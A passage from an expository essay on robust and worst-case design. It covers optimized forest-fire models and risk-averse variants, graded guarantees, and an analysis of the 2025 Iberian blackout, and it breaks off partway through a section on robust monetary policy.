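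The same reasoning applies to the grid. If a forester can clear only straight lines and wants to save as many trees as possible wherever the spark lands, the best layout has two horizontal and two vertical firebreaks. These divide the 32 by 32 grid into nine patches of 100 trees each, so any spark leaves at least 800 trees, a yield of 0.78. The optimizer's forest has a yield above 0.9 under the sparks it was built for, but the forest with straight firebreaks has a yield of at least 0.78 under any distribution of sparks.

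These examples favour hedging, because the unlisted change was a more extreme version of something already in the forester's set, or the set already covered every place a spark could land. A misplaced tree is a different kind of error. If it joins two patches in the hedged forest, the worst spark leaves only 700 trees, below the guaranteed minimum of 800. The hedging forester and the optimizer both made the firebreaks one cell wide because they assumed that firebreaks never fail.

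Similarly, hedging over the probabilities of fire in regions A and B does not protect a region C that the forester has never heard of. The optimizer and the hedger both put all their resources into A and B, leaving none for C. Because the loss is 1 divided by resources, the damage from a fire in C has no upper limit under either plan.

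## A risk-averse forest design

Carlson and Doyle's forester maximizes the average yield, so a 1 percent chance of losing the whole forest counts the same as the certain loss of 1 percent of it. Newman and colleagues argue that this indifference to risk causes the disastrous fires, and that optimization doesn't require it. They replaced the average yield with an objective that weighs large losses more heavily, and called the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

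They compare the original forester to a gambler who maximizes expected winnings. Suppose the gambler bets everything on each round of a game in which the stake doubles with probability 0.6 and is otherwise lost. After ten rounds, the gambler's expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum, but the chance of having anything left is 0.6 percent.

### How the penalty thins the tail

COLD borrows its objective from the economics of risk aversion. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the forester's utility is

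u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

When α = 1, utility equals the surviving share of the forest, as it does for Carlson and Doyle's forester. When α is below 1, each additional loss of the same size reduces utility by more than the one before. With α = −1, for example, the utility of losing half the forest is −2, of losing 90 percent −10, and of losing 99 percent −100. This forester would accept the certain loss of almost half the forest to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 99 percent of it, while Carlson and Doyle's would accept a certain loss of only about 1 percent.

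If α is between 0 and 1, total loss has a utility of zero, and the forester will still risk it for a large enough gain. If α is negative, utility falls without limit as s approaches 1, and no gain can compensate for a total loss.

The forester again chooses each patch size by comparing the harm from a slightly larger patch with the firebreak it saves. In two dimensions the optimum satisfies

p × s^(3/2) × (1 − s)^(α−1) = λ

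where p is the density of sparks and λ is a constant that depends on the total amount of firebreak. With α = 1 the last factor disappears, which leaves the HOT rule. With α below 1 it grows without limit as s approaches 1, so the optimal patch stays smaller than the whole forest even where sparks almost never land.

For Gaussian sparks, the share of fires that burn s or more is then proportional to

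s^(−3/2) × (1 − s)^(1−α)

The first factor is HOT's power law, and the second thins its tail. The table shows the second factor.

| Share of forest burned, at least | α = 0.5 | α = −3 | α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

If the total amount of firebreak is fixed, the extra breaks in areas where sparks are rare have to come from areas where sparks are common. Patches there become somewhat larger, which raises all the COLD frequencies by the same factor.

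Mild risk aversion does little to prevent the worst fires. For α between 0 and 1, fires become more common again under the formula just short of total loss. Only a negative α makes fires of that size vanishingly rare. Newman and colleagues found that with α = −5, fires follow the HOT power law over only about 20 percent of the range of sizes.

COLD makes huge fires rare, but it also assumes a forester who minds them far more. The losses still follow a power law when measured by that forester's utility. With α = −3, a fire ten times worse on that scale is about 22 times rarer.

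### The price of caution

On a 128 by 128 grid with Gaussian sparks, the mean yield was 0.904 for HOT, 0.900 for COLD with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. The stronger risk aversion lowered the yield by 1.6 percentage points relative to HOT. Newman and colleagues add that the loss could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks are more expensive.

As α becomes more negative, the largest patch matters more. In the limit, COLD becomes worst-case design over every place where a spark could land, and the best forest has patches of equal size. A simple layout of this kind, with four horizontal and four vertical firebreaks evenly spaced, does surprisingly well on their grid. It holds 15,376 trees in 25 patches, the largest with 625. At least 14,751 trees survive any spark, a yield of 0.900.

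This guaranteed yield, which requires no knowledge of the sparks, matches the average yield for α = −3 and exceeds the average for α = −5. Newman and colleagues planted trees one at a time and did not search every layout, so their figures probably overstate how much yield a risk-averse design must lose on this grid. On the smaller 32 by 32 grid, a similar guarantee reduces yield more because firebreaks one cell wide take up a larger share of the land.

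Whether reducing risk significantly raises nominal cost depends on the problem, and researchers now have methods for finding out. Bienstock and Sisson (2026), in *De-risking solutions to optimization problems*, adjust a finished solution to reduce risky features such as a concentration of assets. Their procedure either finds an adjustment that lowers the risk without a significant increase in nominal cost or proves that none exists.

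### An untested conjecture

The results so far assume that firebreaks work and that sparks land where the forester expected. Newman and colleagues conjecture that COLD also protects against flawed firebreaks and changes in where sparks land, since its largest patches are smaller. They did not test this, and it appears nobody else has. Vorobeychik and colleagues did change where lightning strikes, but they varied the number of owners, not the owners' attitude to risk.

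Simple arithmetic supports part of the conjecture when the distribution of sparks changes. The average loss can't exceed the size of the largest patch, wherever the sparks land, so shrinking that patch improves the worst case over all spark distributions. But COLD won't do better than HOT under every distribution. If the forester has moved firebreaks away from the corner where sparks are common, and sparks then concentrate there even more than expected, the COLD forest loses more than the HOT forest.

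The argument that a COLD design protects against flaws is weaker. In the earlier example, a stray tree joined a small patch to a large one and raised the expected loss from 1.2 trees to about 21. If a COLD forester had divided the larger patch in two, the loss would have risen to about 11, which is still a tenfold increase. The firebreaks are as thin as before because the model still assumes that they never fail.

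*Robust Fuel Treatment Planning* (2026) applies worst-case design to the Hawkesbury area of New South Wales, Australia. Its model schedules fuel treatments, which reduce the vegetation available to burn, over several periods. Compared with plans that ignored uncertainty, the robust schedules reduced both the worst-case amount of high fuel load and the fuel's connectivity. Their advantage grew with the length of the plan and the amount of uncertainty. The results cover only uncertainty that the planners had modelled, so they don't show how the schedules would perform under other kinds of uncertainty.

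### A hedge in two regions

Doyle and Carlson's two-region problem shows more clearly when caution carries over to unlisted events. The loss from a fire is 1 divided by the resources in its region. The unhedged design is made for a 0.9 probability that the fire is in region A, and it gives A 75% of the resources.

Suppose a hedging agent knows only that A's probability lies between 0.8 and 1. It plans for the lowest value, 0.8, as the earlier hedging forester planned for 0.7, and gives 2/3 of the budget to A and 1/3 to B. If A's true probability is q, the expected loss is

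1.5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 1.5q

At the nominal probability of 0.9, the agent loses 1.65, which is 0.05 more than the unhedged design's 1.60. If the probabilities reverse, which is far outside the agent's set, it loses 2.85, which is 0.88 less than the unhedged design's 3.73. An agent whose set contains every probability chooses the even split, which loses 2.0 in both cases.

The agent had prepared for extra fires in B, and the reversal is again a more extreme version of that. The hedge does better than the unhedged design whenever A's probability is below about 0.86. If every fire starts in A, the hedge does worse, even though this case is inside the agent's set: it loses 1.5 and the unhedged design loses 1.33.

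A different surprise reverses the ranking. Suppose A's probability is 0.9, as expected, but a drought that none of the designers had considered triples the damage from every fire in A. The unhedged design now loses 4.0, the hedged one 4.35 and the even split 5.6. The even split, chosen by the designer with the widest set of probabilities, does worst because it took the most resources away from A to protect B.

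### Guarantees that weaken with distance

An ordinary worst-case design comes with no guarantee outside its set. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, proposed a graded guarantee instead. The designer treats the set as the normal range of conditions and also limits how fast losses can grow beyond it:

loss ≤ worst loss in the normal range + slope × distance from the range

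They give the example of a communication network. Building one that handles the traffic of an extraordinary event with everyday delays would cost too much, but losing all that traffic would also be undesirable. A graded guarantee lets delays grow, but only in proportion to the excess traffic. The designer can set a separate slope for each kind of uncertainty, such as domestic traffic in different countries. In a related method, economists penalize models according to their distance from a preferred one.

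In the two-region problem, the distance is how far A's probability falls below 0.8. The ordinary hedge has a slope of 1.5, so its expected loss rises by 0.015 for each percentage point. If the designer limits the slope to 1, the share r that goes to A must satisfy

1/(1 − r) − 1/r = 1

which gives r = 0.618. The table compares this design with the others.

| Design | Share for A | Worst loss, probability 0.8 to 1 | Loss at 0.9 | Loss after reversal | Loss at 0.9 with drought in A |
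|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 0.75 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary hedge | 0.67 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Slope at most 1 | 0.62 | 1.82 | 1.72 | 2.52 | 4.63 |
| Slope at most 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 2.23 | 5.04 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.60 |

Lowering the slope reduces the loss after a reversal but raises the loss in normal conditions. This is the basic tradeoff of a graded guarantee. Any design that satisfies the graded guarantee also satisfies the ordinary guarantee for the same normal range, so its worst-case loss in that range can't be lower than the ordinary hedge's.

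Losses in a drought also rise as the slope falls, because the distance measures only errors in the probabilities. A designer who thought of droughts could include damage as a second uncertain quantity with its own slope.

Later researchers often used graded guarantees to make designs less cautious. *Globalized Robust Optimization for Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities* allows controlled violations of a constraint in a larger set around the original uncertainty set. Ding, Huang and Wang (2020), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, did the same for sets of probability distributions, and their solutions to a portfolio problem were less conservative than the ordinary worst-case ones. Both results are compatible with the table, because a graded guarantee is stricter than full protection over the small set alone but looser than full protection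 over the large one.

### Limits of graded guarantees

Computing these designs can be hard. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that many problems remain manageable if the constraints are linear in the decisions and in the uncertain data. They also applied the method to controllers that act over a fixed number of time steps, but the amount of computation grew so quickly that even 100 steps were too many for the techniques of 2006.

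Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, identify two further problems with a closely related method called robust satisficing. The designer sets an acceptable cost and finds the decision with the smallest slope, measuring distance from a single prediction rather than from a set.

Sometimes no finite slope exists. Their example is choosing the location of a hub when customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. If customers can be arbitrarily far away, moving a tiny fraction of them far enough makes the total frustration as large as one likes while the prediction error stays small, so no fixed multiple of the error can bound it.

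When a finite slope does exist, the method may not produce a new design. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under fairly mild convexity conditions, some ordinary worst-case design is also an optimal satisficing design. In the two-region problem, for example, the design with a slope of 1 is the same as the ordinary hedge for an agent who thinks A's probability could be as low as 0.724. Choosing the slope is then another way of choosing the width of the uncertainty set.

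*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies in which satisficing generally outperformed ordinary worst-case design when researchers tuned both on data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, because choosing a target cost may be an easier way to find a good set size than choosing the size directly. The paper also deals with uncertain probability distributions, for which the theorem's conditions must be checked separately.

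Kurtz and van Parys propose comparing a decision's worst-case loss at each size of error with the lowest achievable for that size, and keeping the gap small at every size. In the two-region problem, with errors measured from the nominal 0.9, this method gives A about 0.55 of the budget. The worst-case loss is then never more than 0.25 above that of the best design for the same size of error. The guarantee at any one size is weaker than that of a design made for that size. In some problems the smallest achievable gap is large, so no single decision does well at every size.

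Their experiments also give some evidence on how ordinary hedges perform when prices fall outside the uncertainty set. A buyer had to meet a requirement by choosing among 50 goods with uncertain prices. The unhedged plan bought only a few goods, while worst-case design spread the purchases over more of them. With normally distributed prices, the best compromises between average and worst-case cost came from very small uncertainty sets. These sets contained none of the test price lists, so the formal guarantee covered none of the tests, yet the plans still had much lower worst-case costs than the unhedged plan. Beyond a certain size, enlarging the set raised both the average and the worst-case cost.

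This supports the view that hedging can make a plan cautious about cases outside the listed set, because spreading purchases helps against price errors of many sizes. But the test prices came from the same distribution as the data used to build the plans, so the experiment covers larger errors of a familiar kind, like the reversal in the two-region problem, and not new kinds of error, like the drought.

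### Choosing the unit of distance

A slope is hard to interpret until the designer chooses how to measure distance. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) bases the measure on a forecaster's past errors. Each past outcome gets a score for how far it was from its forecast. The designer can use these scores to choose a set large enough to contain the next outcome with, for example, 90 percent probability. The same score measures distance for the graded guarantee.

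They also prove that, under standard convexity conditions and when only the objective is uncertain, the smallest achievable slope equals the rate at which the guaranteed loss rises as the matching uncertainty set grows. In the two-region problem, the agent who allows for probabilities down to 0.724 has a slope of 1, and lowering that limit by one percentage point raises the guaranteed loss by about 0.01. A designer can therefore use the slope to estimate how much a little more protection would add to the guaranteed loss.

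The 90 percent figure depends on whether the next error is statistically interchangeable with past errors. It can fail when conditions change, which is often when a designer most needs the protection.

An agent can also estimate slopes as it learns. In each round, the algorithm in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) chooses the action with the lowest estimated "fragility", the paper's term for the slope. The estimate assumes that each action's reward is near the top of its plausible range, so an action the agent knows little about can look less fragile than it is. The algorithm considers every probability distribution over a fixed list of conditions, but a condition missing from that list has no effect on its estimates.

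## Fires, web files and a blackout: testing the theory

Researchers can check two claims of HOT against real systems. One is that optimizing against common hazards produces heavy-tailed losses, in which huge losses are rare but not negligible. The other is that this optimization leaves a system highly sensitive to disturbances its designers didn't list. Heavy tails alone aren't evidence of this sensitivity, because fires in a self-organized critical forest also have them, yet moving a few of its trees doesn't change the fire statistics.

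Researchers have tested the claim about losses against large sets of records. The claim about sensitivity is harder to test because there are rarely many records of events that designers did not design for. Most of the evidence about sensitivity comes from single failures, such as the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

### Two predictions for the size of fires

Newman, Girvan and Farmer noted that their continuum version of the optimized forest doesn't match real fires. It predicts a cumulative slope of −3/2, while the slope for real fires is about −1/2. A fire 1,000 times larger would be about 32,000 times rarer with the predicted slope, but is only about 32 times rarer with the observed one. In the standard self-organized model, whose slope is about −0.15, it would be about 3 times rarer. The real slope is therefore closer to that model's than to that of the continuum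 version of HOT.

Doyle and Carlson had already fitted the other version of HOT, in which a designer divides a fixed budget among kinds of event, to data on fires and web traffic. They reported "excellent agreement with measured data" for both. Manning and colleagues later explained why the two versions of the theory give different slopes.

In the allocation version, each category of event has a probability p and receives resources r. Sparks are equally likely everywhere within a category, so the best layout is an even grid of firebreaks. In two dimensions, doubling the firebreaks halves the width of each patch in both directions, which cuts its area to a quarter. In d dimensions, leaving out constants,

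loss = 1/r^d

Minimizing expected loss then makes r proportional to p^(1/(d+1)) and the loss proportional to p^(−d/(d+1)). The continuum version has the same relationship between sparks and patch size, so the difference in slopes does not come from the optimization.

They differ because the two versions count events differently. In the continuum version, the map of sparks determines how often fires of each size occur. In the allocation version, Manning and colleagues assume that the categories cover the range of sizes densely and evenly, so ten times as many categories have losses between 10 and 100 as between 1 and 10. A category with ten times the loss is about 32 times less likely, but because there are ten times as many of them, fires in the larger range are only about 3.2 times rarer. This is a slope of −1/2, and the general formula is −1/d.

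For web files, d is 1, because a designer divides a website's material into files much as a forester divides a line of trees into sections. Popular material goes into small files and rarely read material into large ones. The predicted slope is −1. Manning and colleagues say the allocation version agrees well with data on web files, wildfires and power outages.

The agreement depends on the assumption about categories, though. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records satisfy it because they mix data from many systems, or from one system over a long time. A single optimized line of trees with few firebreaks has few large patches, so they had to combine many simulated lines to fill in the tail of the distribution. The slope of −1 for large events also held when the sparks followed a power law instead of an exponential distribution. But this analysis covers only one dimension, and modeling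 wildfires requires two.

The fits are also a weaker test than they appear, because researchers can deduce each category's probability from the ranked events in the data. A good fit then supports the predicted relationship between probability and loss, but it doesn't show that the theory could have forecast fire sizes from a map of where fires start.

Moritz and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, compared the theory with historical fire catalogues and a detailed fire simulation, and found that both agreed with it. Because nobody designs a wild landscape, they interpreted the result as a sign that tradeoffs in robustness underlie the resilience of fire-prone ecosystems. Carlson and Doyle co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test.

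### Why a power law doesn't identify its cause

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but other distributions can look almost straight over a limited range. One is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, describe how Aaron Clauset and colleagues reanalysed data that earlier researchers had identified as power laws by fitting straight lines. Some of the data turned out to be exponential or log-normal. In other cases a power law remained possible, but so did other distributions. Marković and Gros also plot the sizes of wildfires on US federal land and of files on the internet, and neither follows a power law over the whole range.

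Even a confirmed power law could have any of several causes. In self-organized criticality, pressure builds up slowly and is released suddenly. In a second class of models, disturbances and the system's response happen at similar speeds, and the system never reaches a critical point. HOT can also produce a power law without one.

A slope of −1/2 counts against the standard self-organized forest model. But a matching slope is only modest support for HOT, because HOT can produce −3/2 or −1/2 for fires depending on how plentiful the resources are and how the records sample the fires. Carlson and Doyle's test of slightly rearranging a system's parts would be stronger, but researchers can't apply it to a list of fire sizes.

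The sizes of power outages can also fit the theory without showing that protective measures made the grid weaker. To find out whether they did, we have to follow a failure step by step.

### What the Spanish grid was secured against

Grid operators plan by a rule called N-1. If N lines, transformers and generators are in service, the grid must be able to lose any one of them and keep running within its limits. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), the operator can send only 1,000 MW over the pair, because either line might have to carry everything. The rule is a form of worst-case design, and its uncertainty set contains each single-component failure on the operator's list. Checking all combinations of failures would be impractical, because a grid with 1,000 components has almost 500,000 pairs alone.

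Operators' calculations on the morning of the blackout showed that the grid was N-1 secure, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The US research institute EPRI (2025) found that Spain and Portugal had enough reserves to cover the loss of 2,000 MW, the output of two nuclear units. They also had plenty of inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in the grid's frequency. If a larger loss of generation made the frequency fall, automatic load shedding would disconnect customers until demand matched supply.

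These defences deal with too little power, but the blackout came from too much voltage, which depends on reactive power. As Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, coils and capacitors in an alternating-current grid store energy and return it twice in every cycle. Reactive power is this back-and-forth flow. By convention, coils absorb it, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line acts mostly like a coil and a lightly loaded one mostly like a capacitor, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry little power. Reactive power can't travel far, so operators have to control voltage locally.

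Spain had few ways to absorb reactive power quickly. Conventional generators can adjust their absorption automatically, but only ten conventional power stations were supporting the voltage that day. Few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Those plants could have helped, but Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to connect them by hand.

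Spain's voltage limits left almost no safety margin. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so some could be free to disconnect at the highest voltage the rules allowed.

### From oscillations to collapse

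A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated the blackout and published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, oscillations and generators that disconnected.

The trouble began about half an hour earlier with two episodes of oscillation in power, frequency and voltage. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, was at 0.63 cycles per second and came from the electronic controls of a renewable plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was at about 0.2 cycles per second and followed a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe.

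Operators responded in the standard way, by reducing exports to France and reconnecting ten transmission lines that had been out of service. The oscillations stopped, but each line now carried less power, so voltages rose. By 12:32 they had settled below 420 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The table shows what followed, with figures from Power Magazine's account of the final report.

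| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| | Net demand on local grids rises | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose solar generation | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect | 928 MW |
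| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, fails | |

Every reduction in output raised the voltage, because the lines carried less power and the plants absorbed less reactive power. Under the fixed ratio, a plant absorbed up to about one megavar (a unit of reactive power) for every five megawatts of output, so a drop of 500 MW could remove about 100 megavars of absorption. Plants that responded to voltage would have absorbed more as it rose, but these absorbed less, which pushed the voltage up further until protective equipment started to disconnect plants. Each disconnection then raised the voltage for the remaining plants.

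In slides on the blackout, Bialek (2026) notes that the transmission voltage was still below 435 kV during the early disconnections. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports a reading of 435.4 kV, just over the limit, at one of the disconnections near Badajoz. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18 (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*). That was 21 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected.

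Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, all the electricity each country was using. More than 50 million people lost power, and in some parts of Spain the outage lasted as long as 16 hours.

### Was the failure on the list?

The loss near Granada was 355 MW, less than a fifth of what the grid's reserves could cover. But an N-1 list of single failures does not include a rise in voltage that makes plants in several regions disconnect within seconds, with each disconnection helping to trigger the next.

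In principle, the rule also prevents such cascades. If every voltage and current stays within its limits after the first failure, no other equipment should disconnect. This works only if the operator's model of the grid is right. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said its daily calculations always assume that generators meet their legal obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75 percent of the time. It also found that some plants' protective equipment reacted to voltages below the legal threshold, or reacted instantly when it should have waited for a brief spike to pass. A cascade could therefore start while voltages were within the limits, even in a grid that was secure according to the calculations.

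The defence plans didn't cover the event either. The panel found that load shedding worked as designed, but that the plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". It also simulated the same events with more inertia, a protection Spain already had, and the grid still fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

The scale that European operators use to classify incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), so it did not count. The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either.

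### Evidence that protection created the weakness

The response to the oscillations is the best evidence for HOT's mechanism. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, describes the measures as part of a protocol shared by the French and Spanish operators. The measures protected the grid against oscillations, a known hazard, but moved it closer to excessive voltage. Operators can reconnect a line to damp oscillations or disconnect it to lower the voltage, but they can't do both at once.

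Shunt reactors posed a similar conflict. The voltage dipped during the oscillations, so operators disconnected some reactors to raise it. When the voltage climbed at 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest by hand. The grid had the means to correct the error but couldn't use them fast enough, like an aircraft whose control surfaces have reached their rate limit.

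How much the measures contributed is uncertain. To find out, engineers would have to simulate the same half hour without them, and the oscillations might then have caused a different failure. The measures' benefit is also disputed. According to ENTSO-E's slides, they damped the oscillations. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) estimates that damping was close to zero in the periods it analysed, and suggests that a protocol meant for natural oscillations may not work on those caused by a faulty controller. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, while Red Eléctrica had an expert on ENTSO-E's panel. If EPRI is right, the operators accepted higher voltages for little benefit.

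The equipment that disconnected the power plants also fits the theory. It protects each plant from damage by high voltage, but here it raised the voltage at the other plants. Some of this harm came from incorrect settings, which are ordinary mistakes. But even correctly set equipment stops a plant from absorbing reactive power just when the grid needs it to.

Load shedding is another possible example, though there is little sign that it changed the outcome. It gave no protection against the unlisted event. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting customers raises the voltage further. EPRI says that this may have made the overvoltage worse, and Bialek's slides list more generator disconnections after the shedding. But the shedding began at 12:33:19, a second after Kaschnitz's point of no return, and the grid would almost certainly have collapsed even without it, perhaps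 slightly later.

Pressure to cut costs may also have removed spare protection, much as Carlson and Doyle's forester plants trees in any firebreak that seems redundant. The number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and its replacement didn't connect in time. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, operators mentioned a shortage of such units in the south and said the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, was an obstacle to getting more.

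### Evidence of ordinary under-preparation

HOT predicts weakness where disturbances are rare, because designers save resources there, but high voltage was not rare in Spain. EPRI describes several years of voltages above the limits, some of which disconnected generators or customers, with the worst problems in the weeks before the blackout. At about 10:30 on the morning of the blackout, high voltage disconnected a customer on the transmission grid. Operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage before the collapse.

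The remedy was also well known. EPRI notes that 10 to 20 years ago, almost all other grids with a large share of renewables stopped running renewable plants at a fixed ratio of reactive power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the Spanish operator had identified the shortfall and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. UKERC agrees that the response to the oscillations made the high voltage worse, but concludes that conditions that day "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

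The panel also found that the causes closely resembled those of an earlier incident in south-east Europe in 2024, and two of its recommendations amend ones made after that incident.

Still, Bialek notes that renewable plants must stay connected through sudden voltage drops, and that researchers had studied overvoltage much less. This is a gap in the list, but preparing for low voltage didn't require neglecting high voltage, because engineers can build a plant to tolerate both.

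On balance, under-preparation explains more of the blackout than HOT does. In HOT, the weakness comes from the same design choices that give good performance, so removing it makes the system worse in some other way. But Spain could have required renewable plants to control voltage without giving up protection against oscillations or lost generation. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. HOT still helps to explain why the grid was so vulnerable at 12:32, since the operators had just used up some of their protection against high voltage to deal with oscillations. With better voltage control, the same response would probably have been harmless.

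### The recommendations

The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of which address the causes of the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The recommendations are voluntary, and ENTSO-E says the technology to carry them out already exists.

Some of the panel's recommendations would add the 2025 failure to the list of events that operators prepare for. The panel wants indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes, defence plans that react to them, and small solar systems that stay connected through high voltage. It also wants load-shedding schemes that avoid disconnecting solar generation along with customers.

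Other recommendations would help regardless of why the voltage rises. Generators should respond to voltage instead of absorbing reactive power at a fixed ratio, and Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would restore a margin below the voltage at which plants disconnect. Because the N-1 calculation relied on protection settings that nobody had verified, grid operators should check that plants' settings are right and investigate unexpected disconnections even when they cause no wider trouble.

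The panel also recommends switching shunt reactors automatically. EPRI warns that engineers have to size and place such equipment carefully, or the switching can itself cause abnormal voltages. But automatic switching worked during a severe fault in Sweden in 2022. The fault, near a transformer, lasted seven seconds, and 35 devices that absorb or produce reactive power switched in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid did not collapse.

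## A central bank that plans for the worst case

A central bank raises its short-term interest rate to bring inflation down and lowers it to encourage spending, without knowing exactly how strong either effect will be. When economists applied robust control to monetary policy around 2000, they mostly found that planning for the worst case made interest rates respond more strongly. Many central bankers instead take the uncertainty as a reason to move gently. If they are right, a hedging agent would do less and be cautious in the everyday sense of the word.

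### Brainard's rule

The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that doubt about the effect of an action favours a smaller action. Suppose a bank wants to lower inflation by y points, and raising the interest rate by x points lowers inflation by a·x points. The bank doesn't know a, but it knows that a has mean ā and variance σ². If the bank minimizes the average squared miss, the best rate rise is

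x = y × ā/(ā² + σ²)

Suppose inflation is 2 points too high, ā is 1 and σ is 0.5. A bank certain that a equals 1 would raise the rate by 2 points, while Brainard's formula gives 1.6. The smaller rise leaves inflation 0.4 points too high on average, but it shrinks the random part of the miss, because the error in a is multiplied by the rate rise x. The average squared miss falls from 1.0 to 0.8. According to the Banque de France, Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared this approach to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is uncertain.

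Brainard's bank minimizes an average over a distribution it trusts, as an LQG designer does. A bank that plans for the worst case, knowing only that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, would instead raise the rate by the full 2 points, which limits the miss to 1 point in either direction. A rise of 1.6 points would leave inflation 1.2 points too high if a were 0.5.

Brainard's rule also has a flaw specific to central banks. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, point out that acting less is justified only if the bank takes the public's expectations as given. Suppose a shock adds 2 points to inflation, and each point of expected inflation adds another point. If people know that the bank offsets only 80 percent of any excess, they will expect inflation to end up 0.5 points too high. The bank then faces an excess of 2.5 points and raises the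 rate by 2 points, which leaves the 0.5 points that people expected. It has raised the rate as much as a bank with no doubts would have, but inflation ends up further from its target.

Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) explains that if people need time to learn how large the shock is, the central bank can start cautiously, but must eventually set the same rate it would set if it had no doubts.

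### A game against an imagined opponent

Economists borrowed control theory to model decision-makers who trust their models, just as control engineers were discovering how badly controllers designed with that trust could perform. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) adopted the engineers' remedy and formulated it as a game.

In a one-variable version of the game, x is the deviation of inflation from its target, u is the bank's action, and w is a disturbance that represents any error in the model.

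rate of change of x = u + w

The bank chooses u to make the following quantity small, and an imagined opponent, usually called nature, chooses w to make it large:

total over time of x² + u² − γ²w²

The first two terms are the bank's losses from missing its target and from taking large actions. The third penalizes the opponent for distorting the model, and γ sets the size of the penalty. When γ is very large, the opponent leaves the model almost unchanged. A lower γ allows larger distortions, so the bank has to prepare for larger errors. The opponent is a device for finding the error that would do the most damage, and the bank doesn't have to believe that anyone wants to harm it.

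To solve the game, suppose that the total from a starting deviation x is Px² when both sides play their best. At every moment, the current terms and the rate of change of Px² must then add up to zero:

x² + u² − γ²w² + 2Px(u + w) = 0

The bank makes the left side as small as possible with u = −Px, and the opponent makes it as large as possible with w = Px/γ². Substituting both gives 1 − P² + P²/γ² = 0, so

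P = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²)

The table shows how P, the strength of the bank's response, changes with γ. The third column gives the cost of correcting a deviation when the model is right, relative to the unhedged rule. The last column is explained below.

| γ | Response P | Cost if the model is right | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.36 |
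| 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.41 | 0.65 |

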